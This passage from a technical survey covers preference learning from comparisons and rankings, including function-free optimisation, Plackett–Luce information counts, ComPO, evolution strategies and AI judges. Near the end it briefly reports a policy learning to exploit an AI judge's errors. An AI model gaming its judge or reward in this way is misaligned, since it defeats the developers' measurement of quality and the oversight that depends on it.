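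They also tested what happens as the data grow, using two versions of artificial preferences. The Bradley–Terry model was true in one version and false in the other, but the closest Bradley–Terry model was the same in both. By 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores had come close to that model's scores in both versions. The average error in the choice probabilities had fallen from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the model was true, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 where it was false, because more labels could not remove the error caused by fitting the wrong model.

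### Optimising without assuming a function

Scheinberg and Xiong assume no scores, so they don't have to decide which scores are right. They start from a preference relation, under which one of any two points is better or both are equally good, and look for a point at least as good as every other. They call this function-free optimisation.

Without a function, accuracy can't be measured as a gap in value. Scheinberg and Xiong instead use the level-set optimality gap of a point x, which is the shortest distance between an optimal point and any point exactly as good as x. For the preferences that come from x₁² + 2x₂², the example in section 2, the points exactly as good as (2.5, −3) form an ellipse around the optimum at (0, 0). The gap is 3.48, the distance from the optimum to the nearest point on that ellipse, although (2.5, −3) itself is 3.91 away.

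At the current point x, the method estimates the direction n that leads most directly towards worse points. If the preferences come from a smooth function with a nonzero gradient at x, n is the normalised gradient. The method then takes a step of fixed length in the opposite direction and keeps the best point so far. Let x* be the optimal point nearest to the starting point. If the preferences are convex, all the points at least as good as x lie on one side of the plane through x perpendicular to n. A walk from x* in the direction n must therefore meet a point exactly as good as x by the time it reaches the plane, so the gap is at most the length of that walk, ⟨n, x − x*⟩.

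By the progress calculation of section 2, K steps of length D/√K with exact directions bring the best gap down to at most D/√K, so a gap of ε takes about D²/ε² steps. Each direction takes Õ(d) comparisons to estimate, for a total of

Õ(dD²/ε²).

In 100 dimensions, reducing the gap to a tenth of D takes at most 2.9 million comparisons with the paper's settings, which allow for errors in the estimated directions.

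Here ε is a distance rather than a difference in value, so this bound cannot be compared directly with those in section 5. If the preferences come from an L-smooth function, a distance of ε means the value is within Lε²/2 of the minimum. Substituting this into the bound gives Õ(dA), the same rate as normalised descent. Scheinberg and Xiong prove that methods that move only along directions they have found need on the order of D²/ε² of them in the worst case. The accelerated method in section 5 needs fewer because it assumes that some scale makes the function convex and smooth with a known L.

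The guarantee also has an exception, because the method may instead reach a point where the boundary between better and worse options curves very sharply. For many preferences, including those from strongly convex smooth functions, this happens only near an optimal point.

Even without the function, several demanding assumptions remain. The answers must be exact, and the preferences must be free of cycles and convex, meaning that a mixture of two points at least as good as x is also at least as good as x. A single patient choosing a lens might roughly satisfy these conditions, but there is no reason to expect them to hold for the parameters of a neural network. The framework also can't settle the disagreement between the two raters, because a preference relation doesn't record how strongly each rater prefers one option to another.

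## Does ranking more answers at once improve preference training?

Many of the pairs that developers use for preference training come from longer ranked lists. The best-known example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model that learned from human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt so that the researchers could collect comparisons faster. Preference training uses rankings to fit scores, whereas ZO-RankSGD in section 4 used them to choose each step of a search.

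### How InstructGPT used its rankings

A labeller first scored each answer from 1 to 7 and noted problems such as made-up facts or harmful advice, then sorted the answers from best to worst. A ranking of m answers contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. About 33,000 training prompts therefore yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, including ties. The researchers fitted the reward model to these pairs with the loss from section 7.

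When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each answer came up in as many as eight different training steps. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking together in a single step. This also reduced computation, because the network processed each of the nine answers once instead of processing each of the 36 pairs separately.

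The labelling interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, and the researchers dropped the tied pairs before training. If people declare a tie whenever a difference feels small, the remaining choices are more one-sided than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and the reward model exaggerates the gap in score between answers.

### How many pairs a ranking is worth

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers give the developer much less information than 36 separate comparisons would. Many of the pairs follow from others, since a labeller who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. The pairs can also share errors, because a labeller who misreads one answer may misplace it in several of them.

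The Plackett–Luce model of section 6 makes it possible to put a number on this. The judge chooses the best of m answers, then the best of the remaining m − 1, and so on. When r options are nearly tied, the choice of the best provides 1 − 1/r units of Fisher information in total, as section 6 showed. This holds whatever the judge chose before, so the amounts for the successive choices add up:

(1 − 1/m) + (1 − 1/(m − 1)) + … + (1 − 1/2) = m − H_m,

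where H_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. A single pair provides 1/2, so a ranking is worth 2(m − H_m) separate pairs. For four answers H_m is 2.08, and the ranking is worth about 3.8 pairs, not six. For nine answers H_m is 2.83, and the ranking is worth about 12 pairs, not 36.

Most of this value comes from ranking the answers below the winner. Picking the winner of nine nearly tied answers is worth only 1.8 pairwise comparisons, the weak gain from noisy winners described in section 6. Each further place adds nearly as much as the first while many answers remain to be ranked. This agrees with Saha and Gopalan's result that ordering the best k items lowers their bound on the number of queries by a factor of k.

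A ranking replaces more random pairwise comparisons when the answers differ widely in quality. Most pairs then have an obvious winner and reveal little, so the information comes from the few close pairs. Because close pairs are rare, they seldom share an answer, and the ranking reveals as much about each as a separate question would. As the gaps in quality widen, the number of comparisons that a ranking of four answers replaces rises from 3.8 towards six, the number of pairs it contains.

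### Fitting the whole ranking or its pairs

A developer can fit the Plackett–Luce model to each ranking as a whole, or split the ranking into pairs as InstructGPT's developers did. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse both methods in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights that the developer must learn. With n rankings of a fixed length, both methods have an error of order √(d/n), so four times as many rankings halve the error.

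Zhu and colleagues' bound for the whole-ranking fit also grows with the length of the list, while their bound for the split does not. They attribute this growth to a loose proof. If the model is true, the whole-ranking fit is more accurate with enough data, because it is the maximum-likelihood estimate and so makes the best use of the data. Their simulations used between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine answers, and each answer had three random features. The whole-ranking fit had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater with nine answers.

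The same near-tie calculation shows how large the advantage should be. The values below are in separate pairs.

| Answers ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Value if fitted whole | Value if split into pairs | Value of the winner alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

Splitting keeps 94% of the information in a ranking of four answers and 87.5% in a ranking of nine. A developer who splits rankings of nine therefore needs about 14% more rankings for the same accuracy.

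Splitting loses some information because the two methods weight the places differently. In the whole-ranking fit, an answer gains 1 when the judge chooses it and loses 1/r each time it is among r candidates. With four answers, the first place scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, the second 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 = 0.42, the third −0.08 and the last −1.08. Splitting spaces the places evenly, in proportion to 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The squared correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.94, which is the share of information that splitting keeps.

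When the Plackett–Luce model is fitted to whole rankings, last place counts as the strongest evidence of an answer's quality. The model's Gumbel errors have a long right tail, so chance often lifts a mediocre answer to the top but rarely drops a good one to the bottom.

If the errors are normal instead, the first and last places are equally informative, and splitting the ranking into pairs works better than fitting it whole. When the answers are nearly tied, splitting a ranking of nine keeps 99% of the available information, while the whole-ranking fit keeps only 89% because it weights the places wrongly. The theorem in favour of the whole-ranking fit therefore depends on a detail of the noise that is hard to detect from pairwise answers, as section 6 explained. The total value of a ranking depends less on that detail. With normal errors, a ranking of four is worth 3.6 pairs and a ranking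 of nine is worth 10.9.

Zhu and colleagues also show that scores that are accurate on average do not guarantee a good policy. In an example with four possible answers, a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however much data the developer has. They address this by lowering the scores of answers that the data cover poorly. Rankings have the same problem, since a longer list doesn't help with kinds of answers that never appear in it.

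### A guarantee that improves with the length of the list

For some years, the theory of preference training gave no reason to prefer longer lists. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that three earlier guarantees got worse by a factor of m² or m³ for lists of m answers. They designed a method whose guarantee improves as lists grow. For each new prompt, the learner starts with the pair of answers whose comparison it estimates will be most informative. It then adds answers one at a time, as long as they don't lower the average uncertainty in the list.

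After T rankings of m answers, the policy's average score is within order d/√(mT) of the best possible, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the number of rankings needed for a given accuracy falls in proportion to 1/m. Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d/(m√T), which would allow the number of rankings to fall in proportion to 1/m². That seems too optimistic, because a ranking consists of m − 1 choices, and each gives only limited information when the features have bounded size. The information from a ranking therefore cannot grow faster than m.

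The product mT in the guarantee is the total number of answers shown, so a thousand rankings of four come with the same guarantee as 2,000 pairs. The judge answers half as many questions but reads the same number of answers. The near-tie calculation is more favourable to ranking, with the thousand rankings equivalent to about 3,800 pairs.

In experiments on artificial and real data, Lee and colleagues' method did better with longer lists. Splitting the rankings into pairs also worked better than fitting them whole, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues had found. Lee and colleagues' method makes small updates after each ranking instead of refitting the model to all the data, so the argument that maximum likelihood is most efficient does not apply directly.

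### Rankings from a vision-language model

An AI judge can rank thousands of lists without getting tired. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested whether such rankings train a simulated robot arm better than pairwise comparisons do. The arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. The judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. It ranked images from the arm's attempts by progress on the task.

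After a warm-up, training ran for 182 rounds. In each round, the judge answered four questions about randomly chosen images, the researchers updated the reward model, and the robot practised with the new rewards. The questions contained two, three, four or five images. The researchers fitted the reward model to the longer rankings both as whole rankings and as separate pairs. They also tested RL-VLM-F, an earlier pairwise method that calls the judge twice per pair, first to analyse the images and then to choose. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

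| Labels | Drawer | Door | Button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one call | 89 | 39 | 38 | 55 |
| Pairs, two calls (RL-VLM-F) | 92 | 39 | 28 | 53 |
| Rankings of 3, whole | 74 | 40 | 22 | 45 |
| Rankings of 3, split | 83 | 44 | 36 | 54 |
| Rankings of 4, whole | 86 | 48 | 41 | 58 |
| Rankings of 4, split | 84 | 52 | 45 | 60 |
| Rankings of 5, whole | 81 | 54 | 26 | 54 |
| Rankings of 5, split | 89 | 47 | 7 | 48 |

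Pairs gave the best result for the drawer task and rankings for the other two, but no list length was best for all three. When the images are nearly tied, four rankings of five images are worth about 22 pairs, so they should have had a large advantage over four pairs, but this advantage didn't appear in the success rates. The standard errors for each task are as high as 22 percentage points, so the experiment cannot rule out a moderate gain.

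The judge's accuracy may have limited the robot more than the number of labels did. The study's "oracle" reference reached 100% for the door and 88% for the button, far above every method that relied on the judge. If the judge often misread the images, longer lists would have added more of its mistakes along with more information.

Katkuri and colleagues made nine comparisons between whole and split rankings. The only one with a p-value below 0.05 was for the button with rankings of five (26% against 7%, p = 0.045). With nine independent tests, there is a 37% chance that at least one falls below that level by luck. Correcting for the number of tests raises the p-value to 0.405. The researchers still treat this result as evidence for the whole-ranking fit, which is more than it can support.

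They also tried a single ranking of three images per round for the drawer. This took 182 calls to the judge, compared with 728 for four pairs per round and 1,456 for RL-VLM-F. The success rate fell to 49% with the whole-ranking fit, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%. A drop is consistent with the near-tie calculation, in which one ranking of three is worth 2.3 pairs, not four. The judge received three images per round with the single ranking and eight with the four pairs, so a developer who pays by the image would save about 60%, not the 75% implied by the number of calls.

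### Comparing groups instead of ranking

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to get more labels from each question. Its interface arranges videos of a robot's behaviour in a circular chart, with similar videos next to each other. The user selects two groups of videos and says which group is better. The program then creates as many pairs as there are videos in the larger group, with each video in at least one pair.

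Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to move forward, spending 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairwise comparison. The groupwise interface produced 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of them were wrong according to the robot's true reward, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise interface. The groupwise interface also led to a better final policy in seven of the ten sessions, although the sample was too small for the difference in reward to be significant. Participants found the groupwise interface more efficient but harder to use, and some found it more mentally demanding.

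The 86.7% figure counts the pairs the program created, not the judgements people made. All the pairs from one comparison of groups rest on the same judgement, so they are worth less than separate answers. The researchers ran into this problem when they used every possible pair between the two groups, as an earlier system had done, and the robot often got stuck with a poor policy. InstructGPT's developers had seen a similar problem when they shuffled their pairs.

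Simulations with artificial users tested the effect of the number of preferences separately from their quality. When each method was limited to 400 questions, groupwise comparison yielded about 1,200 preferences and did somewhat better than pairwise comparison on average, but not significantly. When both methods had the same number of preferences, groupwise comparison did significantly worse. A version in which the artificial user also chose which groups to compare did better than pairwise comparison with equal questions, but its lead with equal preferences was not significant. That user could see each group's true average reward, which favoured this version.

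### Listwise training of language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), described in section 7, also works with rankings. The unknown number Z still cancels, because it scales every option's weight by the same factor in each choice of the Plackett–Luce model. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole ranking, which for two answers is the ordinary DPO loss.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts this loss to rankings that may contain mistakes by guarding against the ranking that would give the highest loss. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, but the worst one is easy to find because it always runs from the lowest current score to the highest. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) combines rankings with alternatives to the KL divergence for measuring how far the policy has moved from the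 starting model.

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on either the single best answer from a list or the best few in order. Their approach did better than pairwise methods on two standard benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Naming the best two generally worked better than naming only the best. This agrees with the near-tie calculation, in which the best two of four answers, in order, give as much information as 2.8 pairwise comparisons, and the winner alone gives as much as 1.5.

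Part of the improvement over pairwise methods may come from the shape of the loss rather than from the longer lists. One of the two choice models that Tang and Feng used is a version of the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it is from a central ranking. For a pair whose winner scores g more than its loser, the Mallows loss is proportional to 1/(1 + e^g). If the loser scores 5 more than the winner, the DPO loss is 5.0 and keeps rising as the error grows, while the Mallows loss is already at 99% of its maximum, so a mislabelled pair has only a limited effect. The Mallows loss also performed well on ordinary pairs.

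### Reading, sorting and mistakes

Whether ranking a long list saves effort depends on what takes up the judge's time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions described images. A rating took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading the caption. Comparisons were not clearly faster, probably because they required about twice as much reading.

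Suppose the cost is proportional to the number of answers read. The next table shows how much the developer learns per answer. It gives this first in bits, for a judge who never errs, and then for near ties under the Plackett–Luce model, on a scale where a pair counts as 1.

| Answers in the list | Exact winner (bits) | Exact ranking (bits) | Noisy winner | Noisy ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
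| 3 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 2.05 | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2.77 | 0.23 | 3.2 |

Picking only the best of m answers gives at most log₂(m)/m bits per answer. This peaks at three answers, only slightly above the value for a pair, and with a noisy judge any list longer than a pair is worse. A full ranking gives more per answer as the list grows, although with a noisy judge the value per answer never exceeds four times that of a pair. InstructGPT's labellers had to read and score every answer anyway, so ranking added only the work of sorting.

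Ranking items by comparing them in pairs can be slow. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), participants compared every possible pair and preferred the resulting rankings to those from their star ratings or numerical estimates, but the comparisons took longer overall. The researchers calculated that choosing each comparison based on earlier answers would have made the times similar.

Sorting nine answers takes at least 18.5 comparisons on average, even with an efficient method, but the resulting ranking is only as informative as 12.3 separate pairs when the answers are nearly tied. Separate pairs are therefore more efficient if reading takes no time. By a rough calculation, rankings of four are more efficient than pairs unless one comparison takes more than about 4.4 times as long as reading one answer. For rankings of nine, the threshold is about 2.5 times. Rankings are thus better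 suited to long answers, and pairs to images that a judge can take in at a glance.

These figures assume that the judge is equally reliable with every list length. Zhu and colleagues cite psychological research on the limits of human memory and a recommendation to compare no more than seven options. InstructGPT's longest lists exceeded that limit. Kompatscher and colleagues limited the groups in their simulations to eight videos for a similar reason. When the lists in the robot experiment grew from four images to five, success at pressing the button fell from 41% to 26% with the whole-ranking fit and from 45% to 7% with the split. Katkuri and colleagues had expected that longer lists might contain more images that are hard to tell apart. But success at closing the door rose from 48% to 54% with the whole-ranking fit, so the evidence is mixed.

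Longer lists also give judges more opportunities to declare ties. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared pairwise judgements of aesthetic quality with individual ratings and found that people agreed more closely when they judged pairs. Each person's share of ties ranged from none to 26%, and people who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Some of their ties probably hid real differences, and a developer who drops ties would lose those differences.

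A small loss of reliability can cancel the benefit of a longer list. Going from four answers to nine raises the value per answer read from 1.9 to 2.7. Near ties, information is inversely proportional to the square of the judge's noise, so a 20% increase in noise would cancel this gain. That increase would lower a judge's accuracy from 73% to 70%. None of these experiments measured how the same judge's error rate changes with the length of the list. A developer could measure this cheaply by including some pairs twice, once on their own and once within a longer list.

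## Can a model be trained from comparisons without a reward model?

A developer could apply the methods of sections 2 to 6 directly to the model's parameters instead of fitting a reward model or using DPO. This would mean changing the parameters slightly, finding out whether the new model is better, and updating them accordingly. The hard part, as section 7 noted, is telling which of two nearly identical models is better.

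### Asking people about two policies

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, have people compare what the two policies do. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, such as a robot's run. In each round, their method, ZPG,

1. draws a random direction v of length 1 and forms a second policy by moving the parameters from θ to θ + μv;
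2. runs both policies N times, which gives N pairs of trajectories;
3. asks M people which trajectory in each pair is better;
4. converts each pair's share of votes into a difference in reward, and averages these differences;
5. multiplies the average by (d/μ)v to estimate the gradient, and takes a step along it.

Step 4 requires a known link function, the curve that turns a difference in reward into a chance of being preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one option is preferred in 73% of comparisons with another, its reward is higher by about 1.

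The learner has to convert each pair's vote share into a difference in reward before averaging. Suppose the perturbed policy's trajectory is worse by 1 in 70% of pairs and better by 3 in the other 30%. The perturbed policy is better by 0.2 on average, but only 47% of all votes favour it. Converting each share first gives −1 and 3, which average to the correct 0.2. Each pair needs many voters because its share is converted separately. A single vote gives a share of 0% or 100%, which would convert into an infinite difference, so the method also caps the shares.

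The conversion recovers actual differences in reward, so the learner can subtract a KL penalty that it calculates itself. Exact comparisons would not allow this (section 5).

The theory assumes that the average reward is a smooth function of the parameters and that every vote follows the same link function. If H is both the number of steps in a trajectory and the largest possible reward, the average squared length of the gradient after T rounds is at most of order

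Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd^(3/2)/√N.

The first term comes from moving in random directions, the second from having only M voters per pair, and the third from randomness in the trajectories. Reducing the squared length to ε takes on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ votes, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With 100 parameters, d⁸ is 10¹⁶. The vote count is an upper bound, so fewer votes may be enough.

The bound also omits a large constant. It treats the steepness of the inverse link function as fixed, but under the Bradley–Terry model this steepness can reach about e^H, or 500 million for H = 20. True differences of 10 and 20 both produce nearly unanimous votes, so it is hard to tell them apart from the votes.

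Chen and colleagues (section 6) object that a known link function is too strong an assumption. Some errors in the link function do no harm. If voters are twice as sensitive as a Bradley–Terry learner assumes, every estimated difference doubles and the gradient keeps its direction. An error in the shape of the curve is worse, because it changes large differences relative to small ones. Chen and colleagues' estimator needs no link function, but it assumes that the quality of each sampled result changes smoothly with the parameters. Text can violate this assumption, since a tiny change in the parameters can alter one word and then everything after it.

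Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a 5 × 5 grid, where a simulated agent makes 20 moves and collects rewards. The agent's policy has 100 parameters, one for each combination of cell and move. Each update used a million votes, with 1,000 simulated voters for each of 1,000 pairs of trajectories. ZPG reached an average reward of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model followed by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A version of DPO that collects new votes during training reached 1.71, and ordinary DPO reached −4.13. The margin of error was 0.09 for each method, so ZPG's lead over the reward model with PPO is small.

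The grid also puts DPO at a disadvantage. The agent moves 40% of the time in the opposite direction to the one it chose, and the formula behind DPO does not hold with such random disturbances. This weakness does not affect the training of a language model, because the word it chooses always appears in the text.

### Calculating the comparison from old labels

*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of answers that already have labels, so no one has to give judgements during training. For each pair, a perturbed model counts as better than the current model if it gives the preferred answer a higher probability and the rejected answer a lower one. Otherwise it counts as worse. One label can therefore decide any number of comparisons between parameter settings.

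ComPO uses only "noisy" pairs, meaning those whose two answers the starting model gives similar probabilities (within a factor of 20), whether or not their labels are correct. DPO can go wrong on such pairs because it can widen the gap between the two answers while making both less likely, which shifts probability to other answers. In one example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" much more likely.

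The researchers first run DPO on the remaining pairs, then ComPO on 100 noisy ones. For each noisy pair, ComPO

1. perturbs only the output layer, which has 130 million parameters in the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B;
2. tests 1,600 to 1,800 random perturbations and adds them up, with a minus sign for those that count as worse;
3. sets all but the largest entries of the result to zero;
4. takes a step, unless fewer than 20% of the perturbations counted as better.

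A short calculation shows what this estimates. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. A small perturbation counts as better if it points uphill along g⁺ and downhill along g⁻. By symmetry, the average of such perturbations points along

g⁺/‖g⁺‖ − g⁻/‖g⁻‖.

A short step in the ComPO direction makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, unless their gradients, g⁺ and g⁻, point exactly the same way. DPO moves along g⁺ − g⁻, which can make both answers less likely. This happens when g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1), where the DPO direction is (−1, −1). The ComPO direction is then about (0.11, −0.45), which still raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

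ComPO's advantage on noisy pairs thus comes from giving the two gradients equal length. A developer could compute the same direction with backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, without any perturbations. The main benefit of the comparisons is lower memory use.

A more serious problem is that the theorem behind ComPO assumes there is a smooth function f that is lower at one parameter setting than at another exactly when the first setting counts as better. No such function exists for the following log-probabilities.

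| Setting | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | −50 |
| B | −49 | −49 |
| C | −48 | −49.5 |

Neither A nor B counts as better than the other, so f must be equal at both. The same is true of A and C, so f must be equal at B and C. But C counts as better than B, so f must also be lower at C, which is a contradiction. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any model whose two probabilities can vary like this.

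### ComPO's results

The main results table in the 2025 paper shows the best of five ComPO runs. The averages in the appendix are a fairer comparison with DPO. Both benchmarks below give the percentage of answers that an AI judge prefers to a reference model's, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: ComPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: ComPO |
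|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7 | 11.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1 | 25.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1 | 4.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6 | 34.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 |

ComPO gains 0.5 to 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard it gains almost nothing, and with one model it loses 4.5 points. The researchers attribute that loss to shorter answers, since Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

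*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a version of ComPO that still takes its labels from the old pairs but also generates new, unlabelled answers. The learner uses these answers to measure how far the model has moved from its starting point, and takes shorter steps when it has moved too far. Gemma-3-4B scored 38.3 on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO, 40.0 after the original ComPO and 42.1 after the version with shorter steps.

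### Evolution strategies for language models

The evolution strategies of sections 3 and 4 can also train a language model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025) create 30 variants of a model by adding random noise to every parameter. They score each variant on a task, then normalise the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. To update the model, they combine the noise from all the variants, weighted by the normalised scores.

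Their test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The baselines were two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above average. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
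| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

This method uses the scores themselves, but others use only ranks. *EA4LLM* (2025) can use either adjusted scores or rank-based weights, which rise in equal steps from −1 for the worst variant to 1 for the best. With five variants, the weights are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. These rank-based weights are the same as those ZO-RankSGD gives to a full ranking, apart from a constant factor (section 4).

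Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from scratch using only whole-number arithmetic. For each pair of variants, made with opposite perturbations, the learner used only one bit, the sign of the difference between their scores, as in section 2. With populations of up to 1,048,576 variants, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional model trained with backpropagation.

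In all these cases a computer calculates the ranks or signs from a known score. The experiments therefore show that a learner can do without most of the information in a score, but they don't test whether it can learn when nobody can calculate the score. The result is consistent with the rough calculation in section 4 that ranks are about 95% as efficient as values. More recent work also relies on known scores or losses. *DART-ES* (2026) gives harder examples more weight in the reward, and *Beyond the Capability Boundary* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model on differences in loss. The method in the second paper solved 23 of 50 difficult problems, compared with 16 for reinforcement learning.

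### Does the number of parameters matter?

Thirty random directions span only a tiny part of a space with 8 billion dimensions. If the query bounds from the earlier sections held for this problem, the evolution strategy would have made no visible progress.

One explanation is that the function has a low effective dimension, meaning that it curves strongly in only a few directions. Suppose f is quadratic, and let C be the sum of its curvatures along all d axes. A step of length η in the better of two opposite random directions changes f by an average of

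−0.8η‖∇f‖/√d + η²C/(2d).

With the best choice of η, this lowers f by 0.32‖∇f‖²/C. An ordinary gradient step lowers f by ‖∇f‖²/(2L), where L is the largest curvature. That is about 1.6r times as much, where r = C/L is the effective dimension, so the slowdown from using random steps depends on r rather than d. If f curves equally in every direction, r equals d. If f curves equally in 100 directions and is flat in all others, r is 100 even with billions of parameters, because most of each random step goes in flat directions, where it doesn't affect f. The lower bounds of sections 3 and 5 do not rule out this faster progress, because their hard functions curve in many directions.

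The Countdown results fit this explanation, although solving a task is only indirect evidence about curvature. The explanation seems to apply to fine-tuning, where the model already has most of the skills it needs. Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch needed large populations. They also proved that, if the perturbations are small enough, the average update approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters grows. But that average is over all possible perturbations, so the proof does not show how many the learner has to try.

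Changing a model's parameters in directions that don't affect the training loss may still affect something else. In *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment*, Huang and Galatolo (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the DPO loss, using differences in the loss between opposite perturbations. When they perturbed all the parameters at random, the training loss at times fell slightly lower than with their own method. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers in only 26% of cases, and the starting model's in 37%. Random movement in directions that don't affect the loss could also explain the problem named in the title of *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026).

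Huang and Galatolo's method searches a smaller space. In each layer, it measures how the network's internal activity differs between the preferred and the rejected answer, and perturbs the layer only in ways that respond to the main differences. For a layer with 1,500 inputs, keeping four differences reduces the number of directions to search by a factor of 375.

| Perturbations | Better than the starting model | Worse than the starting model |
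|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 25.8% | 37.4% |
| Subspace from the activity for both answers | 30.6% | 31.6% |
| Subspace from the difference in activity | 34.6% | 28.6% |

In direct comparisons, both subspaces did better than perturbing everything, and the best version did about as well as ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that a well-chosen subspace helps. The evidence for choosing it by the difference in activity is weaker, because that version beat the other subspace by only 35% to 32%, which could be chance with 500 prompts. The subspace can also be too small, since training was unstable with a single difference and steadier with four or eight.

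Another possible explanation is sparsity, which ComPO's theorem relies on. If only s parameters matter, the number of comparisons needed per step grows like s log(2d/s), as in section 2. ComPO's results improved when it kept only the largest 1% to 6% of entries, which might suggest that few parameters matter.

However, the entries it keeps are probably mostly noise. With 1,600 perturbations of 130 million parameters, the estimated direction is about 89.9 degrees from the true one. In pure noise, about 1.2% of entries would exceed the threshold for Mistral-7B, and the reported figure is 1.18%. The strictest threshold in the 2026 tests would keep 0.4% of entries in pure noise, but it kept only 0.15%. A sparse gradient strong enough to detect would leave more large entries than pure noise does. Removing the small entries also makes the step about 70% shorter, which may be the real reason for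 the better results.

### Letting an AI model judge

An AI judge can answer far more comparison questions than people can, and its verdict can serve directly as a reward, without a separate reward model. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), the policy receives a reward of 1 if a judge prefers its answer to an opponent model's answer, and 0 otherwise.

That paper also argues that learning from comparisons needs on the order of 1/ε samples, while learning from scores needs 1/ε². It bases this on general results in learning theory, but the bounds in section 6 for Bradley–Terry noise do not support this advantage.

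Comparing answers can take longer than scoring them, even with an AI judge. Scoring eight answers to a prompt takes eight assessments, while comparing every pair takes 28. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that GRPO took about six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a scoring judge. In the same paper, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a judge that reasons before deciding performed well according to a stronger judge, but a policy trained with a judge that does not reason learned to exploit that judge's errors. A policy can therefore still learn to exploit a judge's errors when there is no reward model.

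Comparisons can also guide a search that does not change the model's parameters. In *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes answers, compares them in pairs and uses the winners to propose better ones. A Bradley–Terry model combines the comparison results. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) uses a pairwise judge to accept or reject each change to an AI agent.

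The next table separates the methods by whether the learner can calculate the objective itself.

| Method | What the learner varies | Source of the signal | Can the learner calculate the objective? | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | All parameters | Simulated voters | No | 100 parameters |
| ComPO | Output layer | Old labels and the model's own probabilities | Yes | 9 billion |
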